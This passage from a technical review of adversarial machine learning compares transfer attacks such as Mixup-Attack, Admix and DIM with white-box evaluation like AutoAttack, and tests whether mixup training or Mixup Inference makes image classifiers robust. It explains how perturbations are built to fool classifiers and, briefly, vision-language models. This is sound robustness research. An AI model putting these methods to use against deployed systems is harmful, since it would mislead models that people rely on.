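The ablation adds the parts of the attack one at a time, again with ResNet18 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim. Success rates are in per cent.

| Parts of the attack | Mixup, UCM | Mixup, AID | Mixcut, UCM | Mixcut, AID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 31.7 | 56.4 | 31.7 | 56.4 |
| With the feature term | 64.6 | 64.5 | 43.1 | 61.3 |
| With the feature term and momentum | 70.9 | 77.0 | 64.3 | 76.5 |

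For Mixup-Attack on UCM, the feature term accounts for 33 of the 39 points gained. In the other three columns, momentum adds more than the feature term. For Mixcut-Attack on UCM, for example, momentum adds 21 points and the feature term adds 11. But momentum comes from MI-FGSM, which was already several years old, and Xu and Ghamisi did not include MI-FGSM in the comparison or add momentum to the other attacks.

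Even the 33 points may not all come from the feature term. Xu and Ghamisi mention using "scale augmentation" and cite Lin and colleagues' SIM, which averages gradients over dimmed copies of the image, but they don't specify which attacks used it. The first row of the ablation matches I-FGSM's results in the main comparison to two decimal places on both datasets, so it is probably plain I-FGSM without dimmed copies.

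Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025) ran the published code on compressed networks in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*. They also gave formulas for three of its attacks, which are indirect evidence of how the code works. Their loss for Mixup-Attack sums the cross-entropy over five dimmed copies of the image, while their formulas for FGSM and Jitter use only the image itself. If the original experiments did the same, the rise from 31.7% to 64.6% combines the effects of dimming and the feature term, because only the new attacks used dimmed copies. Dimming alone can have a large effect. In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, it added 26 points to MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception-v4.

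This evidence isn't conclusive, because Schotthöfer and colleagues' formulas differ from the original paper in other ways. For example, they include a random blend of the clean and the perturbed image that Xu and Ghamisi's algorithm doesn't have. An ablation with separate rows for momentum and dimming, both without the feature term, would have settled the question.

### The size of the budget

Xu and Ghamisi set both the budget $\epsilon$ and the step size $\alpha$ to 1 without stating the unit. It is also missing from the instructions that IARAI, the institute where they worked, published with the code. If pixels run from 0 to 255, the attack could change each one by at most one level, which is hard to reconcile with such high transfer rates. If they run from 0 to 1, the budget covers the whole range and imposes no limit.

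The budget is most likely measured in standard deviations of the pixel values. Image networks commonly take inputs standardised by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Schotthöfer and colleagues standardised the UCM images this way before running the same code, using standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1. In these units, a budget of 1 allows changes of about 57 or 58 levels out of 255.

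That is more than three times the 16 levels in the Admix experiments and about 14 times RobustBench's ImageNet budget. Xu and Ghamisi describe the attacked images as very similar to the originals, which is still possible, since the scaled steps leave most pixels far below the limit. But if the budget is this large, their success rates can't be compared with Admix's. The experiment would also need a control with random noise of the same strength, to show how often such noise alone makes the victim models err.

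### Comparison with other transfer attacks

None of the five baseline attacks was designed to transfer, though attacks that were, such as DIM, TIM, SIM and Admix, were available by 2022. Liu and colleagues later compared Mixup-Attack with attacks of this kind in their work on ships and aircraft. They limited every attack to 30 steps and a perturbation of 16 levels, and attacked only images that every network classified correctly. The table gives each attack's average success rate over five victim networks, in per cent, with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate.

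| Attack | Aircraft | Ships |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.8 | 39.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 32.1 | 62.0 |
| SIM | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| DIM | 51.1 | 56.5 |
| Mixcut-Attack | 38.8 | 76.1 |
| Mixup-Attack | 39.2 | 74.1 |
| Admix | 47.0 | 74.4 |

Mixup-Attack beats PGD by 30 points on aircraft and 35 on ships, much as it beat I-FGSM in the original experiments. It beats MI-FGSM by only 7 points on aircraft and 12 on ships. Admix beats Mixup-Attack by 8 points on aircraft and equals it on ships. DIM, which only resizes and pads the image at random, beats it by 12 points on aircraft. Much of Mixup-Attack's advantage in the original paper therefore seems to come from the choice of attacks it was compared with.

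These figures have weaknesses too. The aircraft results for all these attacks come from another paper. Liu and colleagues also describe Mixup-Attack and Mixcut-Attack as blending the input images, which is how Admix works, so they may have tested something other than the original algorithm.

### Attacks on segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or building, to every pixel of an image. To attack such networks, Xu and Ghamisi add up the cross-entropy over all pixels and build the target from ten randomly chosen training images. They tested the attacks on aerial images of the German town of Vaihingen and satellite images of Zurich, again with four surrogates and nine victims. The success rate is the share of pixels that the victim misclassifies, including any that it would have got wrong without an attack. With FCN-8s as the surrogate and SegNet as the victim, the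 rates were:

| Attack | Vaihingen | Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 24.6% | 18.1% |
| C&W | 31.6% | 28.8% |
| Mixcut-Attack | 44.3% | 45.2% |
| Mixup-Attack | 71.6% | 52.4% |

The paper's discussion gives about 38% for C&W on Vaihingen, but its table lists that figure for a different victim model, U-Net. Momentum adds less than 4 points to either attack on either dataset, so nearly all of the improvement over I-FGSM comes from the feature term and any dimmed copies.

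On whole-image classification, Mixcut-Attack was usually at least as good as Mixup-Attack, but on segmentation it was clearly worse. Xu and Ghamisi suggest that stacking strips changes where pixel values occur but not the values themselves. This may be enough to mislead a network that gives one label to the whole image, but it has less effect on the labels of individual pixels.

The low contrast of the averaged target could be another reason. After Mixup-Attack, SegNet labelled most pixels as low vegetation in the Vaihingen images and as building in the Zurich images. One would expect this if the attack weakened the features that distinguish regions. The Mixcut target has real textures in every strip, some of which may suit the correct class. Repeating the attack with a plain grey image as the target would test this explanation.

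### What "universal" means here

Xu and Ghamisi call their attacked images universal because each is meant to fool many networks. Elsewhere, a universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on many images. The attacker looks for one $\delta$ such that the network misclassifies $x + \delta$ for most images $x$, and can then reuse it without recomputing it.

*TRM-UAP* (2023) describes a way to find a universal perturbation (one pattern that can be added to any image) without training data. The method optimises the ratio of positive to negative activations in a network's convolutional layers, and uses only the layers that detect low-level features to improve transfer. The reasoning behind Mixup-Attack is similar, but Mixup-Attack has to calculate a new perturbation for every image, so the 1,050 test images of UCM need 1,050 perturbations.

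The images are only partly universal, even in the sense of fooling many networks. Xu and Ghamisi give a success rate for each victim but not the share of images that fool all of them. For Mixcut-Attack on UCM with ResNet18 as the surrogate, this share can't exceed 64.3%, the success rate on the most resistant victim, and it could be much lower. They also didn't test any vision transformers, whose early layers work differently from those of convolutional networks.

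### Later attacks on shallow features

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Adversarial Examples Against Remote Sensing Scene Classification via Feature Approximation*, generalised the idea of imitating an artificial image. Their attack moves the attacked image's features closer to those of a "virtual" image designed to belong to no class. They tried both featureless images and images made by data augmentation as targets, on the UCM and AID datasets. The featureless targets are more interesting because they contain nothing from any other class. If they work as well as mixtures, mixing is just one way to obtain a target that belongs to no class.

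For a targeted attack, Zhu and colleagues imitate an image from the desired class instead. They also extended the method to use several surrogate models at once, and report that this version beats existing untargeted black-box attacks by more than 15% on average. Using several surrogates usually improves transfer whatever loss the attack uses, so the gain doesn't necessarily come from the choice of image to imitate.

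*Distillation-Based Cross-Model Transferable Adversarial Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification* also targets shallow features, but without an artificial target. Because attacks computed on a single network transfer poorly to other architectures, it trains its surrogate, a 50-layer ResNet, to reproduce the predictions of two teachers. One is an ordinary ResNet of the same size, and the other is a Mamba network, a newer type that is better at combining information from distant parts of an image. The attack then disrupts the shallow features that matter most to the surrogate's predictions. In tests on 14 models, including vision transformers and Mamba networks, its average success rates on the AID, UCM and NWPU datasets were more than 3%, 7% and 13% higher, respectively, than those of earlier attacks.

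More recently, *Transferability Reinforcement of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reported state-of-the-art transfer on UCM with an attack that combines image transformations hierarchically.

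## How mixing attacks compare with standard adversarial perturbations

The success rates in the previous sections come from experiments with different surrogates, victims, images and budgets, so they can't show which attack is strongest. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses the same test for standard gradient attacks and mixing attacks.

### Results under one protocol

Wang and colleagues computed the attacks in the table below on a 50-layer ResNet, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. They tested the perturbed images on the ResNet itself, on seven other standard classifiers (three convolutional networks and four vision transformers) and on five defences.

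One of the defences is an adversarially trained network. Two others, HGD and NRP, clean the image with a denoising network before classification. Randomized smoothing classifies noisy copies of the image, and DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model.

The table gives success rates in per cent. The averages over groups of victims are calculated from the benchmark's individual results.

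| Attack | Surrogate | Seven standard victims | Adversarially trained victim | Four other defences | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 28.5 | 40.0 | 26.1 | 30.3 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 19.6 | 39.7 | 20.8 | 27.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 34.3 | 40.6 | 29.3 | 38.3 |
| SIM | 100.0 | 48.5 | 40.8 | 35.5 | 47.9 |
| DIM | 98.7 | 50.9 | 41.4 | 37.3 | 49.6 |
| Admix | 100.0 | 61.1 | 41.8 | 41.7 | 56.6 |
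| US-MM | 99.7 | 70.7 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 63.9 |
| Mixed-Frequency Inputs | 95.2 | 71.3 | 49.4 | 59.6 | 67.8 |
| DEM | 99.9 | 76.4 | 45.5 | 51.4 | 68.1 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 96.5 | 60.9 | 87.2 | 91.2 |

Admix, US-MM and Mixed-Frequency Inputs mix in other images. DEM averages gradients over copies of the image resized by different factors, and OPS averages over many transformations combined with random perturbations. Neither DEM nor OPS uses content from another class.

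The published averages include the surrogate, which raises the weaker attacks' averages more. Including it adds 6 points to I-FGSM's average and less than 4 to Admix's. Over the other twelve models, I-FGSM succeeds 21.7% of the time and Admix 53.0%.

On the seven standard victims, Admix beats SIM by 12.6 points, close to the 13 points in the original Admix experiment on Inception-v4. So the original result also holds for newer victims, including transformers, and with a different surrogate. But neither comparison equalises the number of gradients used by the two attacks.

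### Where mixing helps and where it doesn't

Mixing doesn't help on the surrogate, because I-FGSM already fools it on 99.6% of the images. Mixed-Frequency Inputs fools it on only 95.2%, presumably because it calculates its gradients on heavily altered images, which makes them less accurate for the image the attacker submits.

Mixing helps most against undefended models. Switching from I-FGSM to Admix raises the success rate from 33.6% to 77.7% on MobileNet-v2, a small convolutional network, and from 14.4% to 62.5% on Visformer, a transformer. Momentum and dimming account for much of this increase. On ViT, the original vision transformer, Admix reaches only 32.5%.

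The defences behave very differently. Against HGD, success rises from 5.9% with I-FGSM to 50.7% with Admix, a gain like those on undefended models. HGD's classifier isn't itself robust, so a perturbation that gets past the denoiser can still fool it. Admix is much less effective against randomized smoothing and DiffPure, succeeding on 30.1% and 20.7% of images. Mixed-Frequency Inputs reaches 44.7% and 46.5% against the same two defences. This may be because both defences add noise to the image, and Mixed-Frequency Inputs adds strong noise before each gradient calculation, so its perturbations are optimized on noisy images. However, the benchmark doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the mixing.

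Success rates against the adversarially trained victim are the most misleading, because most of the successes are probably images the model would misclassify anyway. Admix scores 41.8%, I-FGSM scores 39.7%, and the lowest score of any untargeted attack in the benchmark is 38.4%. These scores are close together, while the same attacks' scores differ widely on other victims, so the model likely misclassifies a little under 40% of these images without any attack.

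If the classifier's error without an attack is 38.4%, Admix fools it on a further 3.4% of the images, or about one in eighteen of those it had classified correctly. The 2.1-point difference between I-FGSM and Admix amounts to 21 images out of 1,000.

This model is not robust at 16/255, since OPS fools it on 60.9% of the images. DRA, an attack that first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients lead images away from the distribution of normal data, fools it on 70.8%. Against randomized smoothing, DRA reaches 85.7% and Admix 30.1%. Admix's low scores on these two victim models are therefore mostly due to the limits of Admix.

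### Targeted attacks

Targeted success rates include very few errors that the victim model would have made without the attack. Wang and colleagues used 300 steps for targeted attacks. The table again gives success rates in per cent, with the ResNet as the surrogate.

| Targeted attack | Surrogate | Seven standard victims | Adversarially trained victim | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 57.2 | 14.6 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
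| IDAA | 34.3 | 11.3 | 0.1 | 8.7 |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 99.1 | 47.6 | 0.2 | 37.7 |
| Everywhere | 99.8 | 54.0 | 0.2 | 41.3 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 77.6 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OPS | 84.4 | 23.7 | 45.2 | 37.7 |

The Logit attack maximises the target class's raw score. Clean Feature Mixup, which mixes stored features into the surrogate's layers, beats it by 33 points on the standard victim models. Clean Feature Mixup also leads by a wide margin among attacks of its type in the benchmark. L2T, which learns at each step which combination of image transformations to use, has the best result overall.

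The Logit figures look too low to be a fair baseline. The attack succeeds on its own surrogate only 57.2% of the time, although it has the surrogate's gradients, 300 steps and a generous budget. Most of the other targeted attacks in the table exceed 99% on the surrogate. Byun and colleagues measured a 28-point gain over a much stronger baseline on other victim models, which is a more trustworthy estimate.

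IDAA, which mixes patches of a single image, does worse than Logit in the benchmark. Its success rate on the surrogate is only 34.3%, so either its advantage depends on the original test conditions or the benchmark's settings don't suit it.

Most of these attacks almost never make the adversarially trained victim predict the attacker's chosen class, which supports the interpretation of the untargeted results. OPS is an exception. It has the same published average success rate as Clean Feature Mixup, 37.7%, but almost the opposite pattern across victims. Clean Feature Mixup succeeds on standard victims and on HGD, but almost never on the other four defences. OPS does worse on the standard victims but succeeds at least 36% of the time on every defence.

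### Comparisons at equal cost

Giving the standard attacks more steps, to match the number of gradients Admix computes, doesn't help them much. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, ran MI-FGSM and two related momentum attacks for up to 100 steps. All three converged within ten steps, and running them longer sometimes made transfer worse.

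A better use of the extra gradients is to average over more altered copies of the image. Zhao and colleagues compared five attacks that alter the input, giving each the same number of copies. They tested only the core of each attack, so Admix ran without its usual dimmed copies. The surrogate was Inception-v3, and the three victims were standard convolutional networks.

DIM, the oldest of the five, did best in every case. Shifting the image was often second, ahead of dimming, added noise and Admix. All five attacks improved as the number of copies rose from 1 to 5 to 20, with DIM and shifting ahead throughout. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), an expanded version of the study, still finds that DIM outperforms all similar later attacks.

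The number of copies explains why Admix beats DIM by 7 points in the 2026 benchmark, even though resizing seems to be the better alteration when an attacker can use several copies. DIM normally uses one resized copy per step, while Admix uses 15 mixed ones. DEM, which averages over several resized copies, scores 68.1%, compared with 56.6% for Admix and 49.6% for DIM. It also scores slightly higher than Mixed-Frequency Inputs, the strongest attack in the table that mixes in other images.

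Two other results in the benchmark suggest that the content of the add-in image matters little. FoolMix blends the image with blocks of random pixels instead of another photograph and averages 53.1%, not far below Admix. The Style Transfer Method mixes the image with a restyled version of itself and averages 73.0%. Neither is a clean control, because FoolMix also blends in gradients for random labels and the number of copies isn't matched across attacks. But if mixing in a photograph of another class were important, attacks without it would probably score lower.

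Wang and colleagues criticise unfair comparisons in the field more generally. Several newer gradient attacks do worse than an older one that averages gradients over nearby points, and several newer transformations do worse than DEM. They attribute this to papers that leave out relevant baselines, or that compare a new transformation only with attacks that transform nothing. They ask researchers to compare attacks within the same category and to report computational cost. Their own tables don't hold the number of gradients equal across attacks, so the rankings apply to the attacks as published, not to the ideas behind them.

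Image preprocessing also affects the results. Real classifiers usually resize and crop images before classifying them, but many transfer experiments skip this step. Li and colleagues measured its effect using I-FGSM with a ResNet surrogate and a budget of 8/255, half the benchmark's. The victim models' average accuracy was 86.16% without their usual preprocessing and 87.79% with it. Wang and colleagues advise saving attacked images as ordinary image files before testing them, because saving rounds the attack's fractional pixel values to whole levels.

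Perturbations with the same budget can also differ in how visible they are. Zhao and colleagues found that all the transfer attacks they tested were easier to notice than PGD at the same limit of 16/255, according to several measures of perceived difference. An attack alters the picture more when it brings more pixels close to the limit. Better transfer may therefore come with a more visible perturbation, which a table of success rates doesn't show.

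### Vision-language models

Most of these experiments use classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Vision-language models instead take an image and a text prompt and usually answer in text. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) calculate perturbations on an ordinary image classifier and test them on vision-language models, among others.

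Liang and colleagues' attack, PIA, moves the four corners of the image to random positions before each gradient calculation, as if the image had been photographed from another angle. A variant called PIA-Mix combines this with other transformations, but it doesn't have to blend in a second image. They report that both versions outperform the best earlier transfer attacks on multimodal language models.

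In their comparison on ConViT, a transformer classifier, success rates varied widely with the choice of transformation. With a ResNet surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled ConViT 13.7% of the time. Elastic distortions raised this to 23.0%, simpler geometric changes such as rotation and stretching to 41.3%, and changes of perspective to 49.3%. The elastic distortions were the most flexible but helped least, much as too much mixing weakened the attacks in earlier sections.

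None of this shows how much blending two images would add to an attack on a vision-language model. An image-only attack also leaves the model's text input unused. According to the review by Wang and colleagues, attacks designed for these models exploit the shared representation of images and text, and some perturb both at once. Success rates are also harder to define, because someone has to decide when a written answer counts as wrong. For example, it is unclear whether a model that calls a tabby cat "a small striped animal" has failed.

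### Why white-box attacks remain the standard

A transfer success rate depends on both the surrogate and the target, so it can make the target look more robust than it is. With the ResNet as the surrogate, Admix fools ViT on 32.5% of the images, which would put ViT's robust accuracy at no more than 67.5%. But attacks computed on ViT itself fool it on up to 100%. One of these, VDC, fools the ResNet on only 51.6%, while I-FGSM computed on the ResNet itself fools it on 99.6%.

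White-box attacks avoid this dependence on the surrogate, and for that reason AutoAttack consists mostly of them. Croce and colleagues describe it as an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks and report that it lowered almost all the robustness figures it rechecked in a large study. Its standard version has four parts:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy.** This is a form of PGD that adds momentum and reduces its step size when the loss stops improving, so nobody has to tune the step size for each model.
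2. **APGD with a targeted loss.** The attack tries nine likely wrong classes in turn, using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's scores.
3. **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
4. **Square Attack.** This is a random search that changes square patches of the image and uses only the network's output scores. It needs no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

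The loss in the second part avoids the vanishing gradients of overconfident networks. For a true class $y$, a target $t$ and scores $z$, with $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, \ldots$ in descending order, it is

$$L_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)} .$$

Suppose the four highest scores are 9 for the true class, 5 for the target, and 2 and 0 for two others. The loss is then $-(9-5)/(9-1) = -0.5$. If the network multiplies all its scores by 100, the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, but this loss is still −0.5. The loss becomes positive once the target's score exceeds the true class's score.

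As of April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for perturbations of up to 8/255 is a wide residual network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained with 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of images correctly without an attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack. An ordinary network on the same list falls from 94.78% to 0.0%. On CIFAR-100, the highest accuracy under attack in RobustBench is 42.66%, from a network that classifies 75.22% of unaltered images correctly.

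The list also includes a small CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of adversarial training as the benchmark's most misleading victim. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy from 83.34% to 43.21%. The data and the budget differ, so these figures don't apply directly to ImageNet. Still, this network lost almost half of its correct answers under white-box attacks, while the ImageNet model seems to have lost about a twentieth of its own under Admix, which had twice the budget.

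### The worst result for each image

AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds, which additional attacks can lower. One model on the CIFAR-10 list, MeanSparse, had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place. An adaptive attack that replaced the gradient of an unusual component with a usable approximation lowered this to 73.10%, below the current leader. RobustBench therefore treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and looks for the tightest known bound on each model's robust accuracy.

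Transfer attacks can tighten a bound as well. RobustBench lists a defence called Stable Neural ODE, which adds a component meant to damp perturbations to an existing robust network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, but fell to 64.20% when the evaluators also computed APGD on the underlying network and transferred the perturbed images. The underlying network's gradients led to errors that the white-box attacks had missed. DiffPure seems to be a similar case. Zhao and colleagues found that transfer attacks fool it despite its strong reported results against white-box attacks, and OPS fools it on 88.9% of images in the 2026 benchmark.

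A mixing attack can therefore be a useful addition to a white-box evaluation, provided the evaluators combine the results correctly. Let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $k$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ images, the tightest bound from all the attacks together is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_k c_{ik} .$$

An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. Suppose there are ten images, and PGD leaves images 1 to 5 correctly classified while Admix leaves images 3 to 10. The attacks give separate upper bounds on robust accuracy of 50% and 80%, but only images 3, 4 and 5 survive both, so the combined bound is 30%. The average of the two bounds, 65%, isn't useful because PGD alone shows that robust accuracy is at most 50%. Adding an attack that causes no misclassifications would raise the average further but leave the combined bound at 30%.

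All the attacks have to use the same budget, images and victim model. Evaluators also need to record which images each attack succeeded on, because the overlap can't be worked out from the overall rates. The benchmark's published rates show only that the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy at 16/255 is at most 29.2%, the share of images on which DRA failed. With Admix as the only attack, the bound would have been 58.2%.

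In another example, from the original Admix experiments, Admix attacks computed on Inception-v3 fooled each of three ensemble-trained networks on at most 39.2% of the images. Liu and colleagues, who average over 21 stretched and tilted copies per step, report success rates of 96.2%, 93.3% and 89.7% on networks of the same three types, using the same kind of surrogate, the same budget and the same number of steps. The images may differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap this large.

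## Testing models that were trained or defended with mixup

Blended images can help an attacker, but mixup began as a training method, and training on blended images might also make a network harder to attack. Most of the large benefit that early tests suggested disappears when the attacker takes more than one gradient step.

### Large gains against a single step

*Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version of mixup that can blend features as well as pixels. For each training batch, the method picks a layer of the network at random, blends that layer's outputs for two examples, and blends their labels with the same weight. If it picks the input layer, the result is ordinary mixup. Verma and colleagues then attacked the trained networks with white-box FGSM. The table shows accuracy under this attack, and its adversarial training figures come from Mądry and colleagues.

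| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3% | – | 21.5% |
| Mixup | 71.5% | 40.7% | 57.0% |
| Manifold Mixup | 77.5% | 45.0% | 65.9% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 56.1% | – | 72.8% |

Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, both kinds of mixup appear to beat adversarial training, although neither trains on adversarial perturbations. But Verma and colleagues found no significant improvement against PGD, and they warn against treating the FGSM result as evidence of full robustness. Mixup constrains the network only in the directions between examples, while an attacker can perturb an input in any direction.

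In *Mixup Inference*, Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) tested a mixup-trained ResNet-50 against PGD. The network classified 93.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 3.6% after ten steps and 3.1% after 200. Targeted PGD reduced it to 1% or less, so the 3.1% figure overstated the network's robustness.

Verma and colleagues argue that gradient masking isn't the main reason for their gains against FGSM, because PGD with no limit on perturbation size reduced accuracy to 1% for mixup and 0% for Manifold Mixup. This result shows that the gradients can lead an attack to errors over 200 unrestricted steps, but not that the single gradient FGSM uses points to the errors within a small perturbation budget.

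### How one step can miss a nearby error

A network can have a gentle slope at an image and still make an error close by. Suppose an attacker can change two pixels by $u$ and $v$, measured as fractions of the budget, so that both lie between −1 and 1. Let the correct class's lead over its closest rival be

$$m(u,v) = 1 - 0.2u + 0.1v - 1.5uv .$$

At the original image, where $u = v = 0$, the lead falls slightly if $u$ rises or $v$ falls. FGSM therefore moves to $(1, -1)$, where the lead has grown to 2.2. But at $(1, 1)$, the lead is −0.6 and the network makes an error.

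I-FGSM finds the error by taking steps of 0.1. Its first step goes to $(0.1, -0.1)$, in the same direction as FGSM. At that point the gradient with respect to $v$ has changed sign, so the attack starts raising both pixels. After nine steps it reaches $(0.9, 0.7)$, where the lead is just below zero.

If the slopes at the start were steeper, say −0.8 for both pixels, FGSM would move to $(1, 1)$ in one step and succeed. Training that only flattens the slopes around the original image can therefore make FGSM fail without removing the error. Mixup may work partly this way, because it trains the model to change its output gradually between training images but doesn't search for errors around each one.

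### The theoretical case for mixup

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) prove in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* that mixup offers some protection against small perturbations. They begin by rewriting the mixup loss. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so a 70/30 label gives the same average loss as using the first label 70% of the time and the second 30%. Mixup is therefore equivalent to keeping one image's label and moving the image part of the way towards another. With $\alpha = 1$, the image moves a third of the way on average.

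A second-order Taylor expansion around the original images approximates this loss as the ordinary loss plus terms that include a penalty on steep gradients. For logistic regression with weights $\theta$ and centred inputs, the penalty is proportional to $\theta^\top \Sigma\, \theta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. The quantity $\theta^\top \Sigma\, \theta$ is the variance of the model's score across the training data.

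The penalty is weak in directions where the training images hardly differ. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 50 pixel levels in one direction and 1 in another, the penalty on the same weight is 2,500 times as large in the first direction. An attacker who can perturb the input by 8 levels can exploit either direction.

The main theorem covers classifiers with two classes, including networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. If the network classifies every training image correctly, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the average approximate loss under perturbations of up to

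$$\varepsilon_i = |\cos(\nabla f(x_i), x_i)| \cdot c \cdot \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$$

per pixel. Here $f$ is the network's score, $c$ is a lower bound on the root-mean-square pixel value of any training image, and the cosine measures how closely the gradient lines up with the image itself. The last factor is the average distance moved, or one third when $\alpha = 1$. Reducing the mixup loss therefore also reduces an upper bound on the adversarial loss.

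The protected range can be very small. If $c$ is 64 pixel levels and the cosine is 0.018, which is typical of two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, then $\varepsilon_i$ is about 0.4 levels, compared with the usual budget of 8. Covering 8 levels would require a cosine of 0.375. In a test with 100 artificial ten-dimensional examples, Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that training raised the smallest cosine from almost zero to 0.06, and that the cosine exceeded 0.8 for several examples. They don't report cosines for image classifiers.

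The theorem also assumes that the network's score is approximately linear around each image. If that approximation holds, FGSM finds the worst perturbation. PGD has an advantage over FGSM only where the score isn't linear, which the theorem doesn't cover. Zhang, Deng and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to small attacks, which they say tend to be single-step, and leave multi-step attacks to future work.

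### FGSM results in recent papers

Papers on new mixing methods still use FGSM to support claims of robustness. *S²-FracMix* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method that blends parts of an image with fractal patterns and pastes them back into the same image. It lists adversarial robustness among the method's benefits and reports an FGSM error of 72.52%, compared with 75.66% for an earlier method, AdAutoMix. This three-point difference is weak evidence of robustness to PGD, because much larger FGSM gains in the Manifold Mixup experiments came with no significant PGD gain.

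An earlier example, *DiffuseMix* (Islam, Zaheer and colleagues, 2024), has a more basic problem, which is that some of its reported FGSM errors look like ordinary test errors. On CIFAR-100, it reports FGSM errors of 23.67% for ordinary training and 19.62% for PuzzleMix, another mixing method. It also reports accuracies without an attack of 76.33% and 80.38% for the same two methods, so each pair adds up to exactly 100%. The same is true on Tiny-ImageNet. DiffuseMix's own FGSM error on CIFAR-100, 17.38%, is even slightly lower than its error without an attack, 17.50%. These figures aren't usable as evidence of robustness.

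A more informative recent test comes from vein recognition, which identifies people by the veins in their palms or fingers. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AGVBench*, compared 30 augmentation methods and found that those that mix several images generally gave the best recognition. On one set of palm images, mixup raised the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet from 71.45% to 95.27%. Under attack, mixup made this type of network worse:

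| Training | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 40.93% | 30.45% |
| Mixup | 18.80% | 4.87% |

So the FGSM gain on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to every kind of image. Undefended networks rarely keep 30% accuracy under PGD at the usual perturbation budgets, which suggests that this attack was fairly mild. That makes the result more surprising, because the theory predicts that mixup should help against small perturbations. Mixup may have helped the network use fine details of the vein pattern, which small perturbations can easily disrupt, but the comparison of accuracies doesn't test this explanation.

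### Blending as a defence at test time

Pang and colleagues accept that mixup training alone is a weak defence. Their method, Mixup Inference, also blends every test input with clean images before classifying it. If the input is a clean image $x_0$ plus a perturbation $\delta$, and $x_s$ is the added image, the network receives

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda(x_0 + \delta) + (1-\lambda)x_s = \big[\lambda x_0 + (1-\lambda)x_s\big] + \lambda\delta .$$

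With $\lambda = 0.6$, a perturbation of 8 levels shrinks to 4.8. The defence repeats the mixing with different added images and averages the predictions. The version that worked best as a general defence adds images from classes other than the one the network first predicted.

Shrinking the perturbation isn't enough by itself, because the original image shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that, without the defence, a perturbation lowers the true class's probability from 1 to 0.1 and raises a wrong class's from 0 to 0.9. Suppose also that the network is linear between clean images and that the perturbation's effect is proportional to its size. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.6$, the true class then gets $0.6 + 0.4/9 - 0.54$, or about 0.10. The wrong class gets 0.54, so the network still makes the same error.

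The defence works only if the perturbation loses more than 40% of its effect. Pang and colleagues expect this because the attacker designed the perturbation for $x_0$, but the network receives it on top of a random blend. Their main experiments tested an attacker who didn't know about the blending. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under a 200-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Interpolated adversarial training combines mixup with adversarial perturbations.

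| Network and test-time defence | No attack | PGD, unaware of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 93.8% | 3.1% |
| Mixup, with Mixup Inference | 83.9% | 18.3% |
| Mixup, with random cropping and resizing | 83.3% | 28.3% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 89.7% | 42.5% |
| The same, with Mixup Inference | 84.2% | 63.3% |
| The same, with random cropping and resizing | 83.9% | 60.3% |

Random cropping, which doesn't blend inputs, did better than Mixup Inference on the mixup network and nearly as well on the other network. Much of the improvement may therefore come from changing the input in a way the attacker didn't expect.

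Pang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which left the stronger network with roughly 57% accuracy. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) considered this suspiciously close to the result of the unaware attack. They found in the published code that the adaptive attack computed a separate perturbation for each of several blends and then averaged the perturbations. This wastes much of the budget when the perturbations disagree. If nine of them raise a pixel by 8 levels and six lower it by 8, the average changes the pixel by only 1.6 levels.

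Tramèr and colleagues averaged over the blends inside each gradient calculation instead. At every PGD step, their attack draws new images to blend in, runs the whole defence and computes the gradient of its averaged output:

$$\nabla_x F_{MI}(x) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x_s}\big[\nabla F(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x_s)\big],$$

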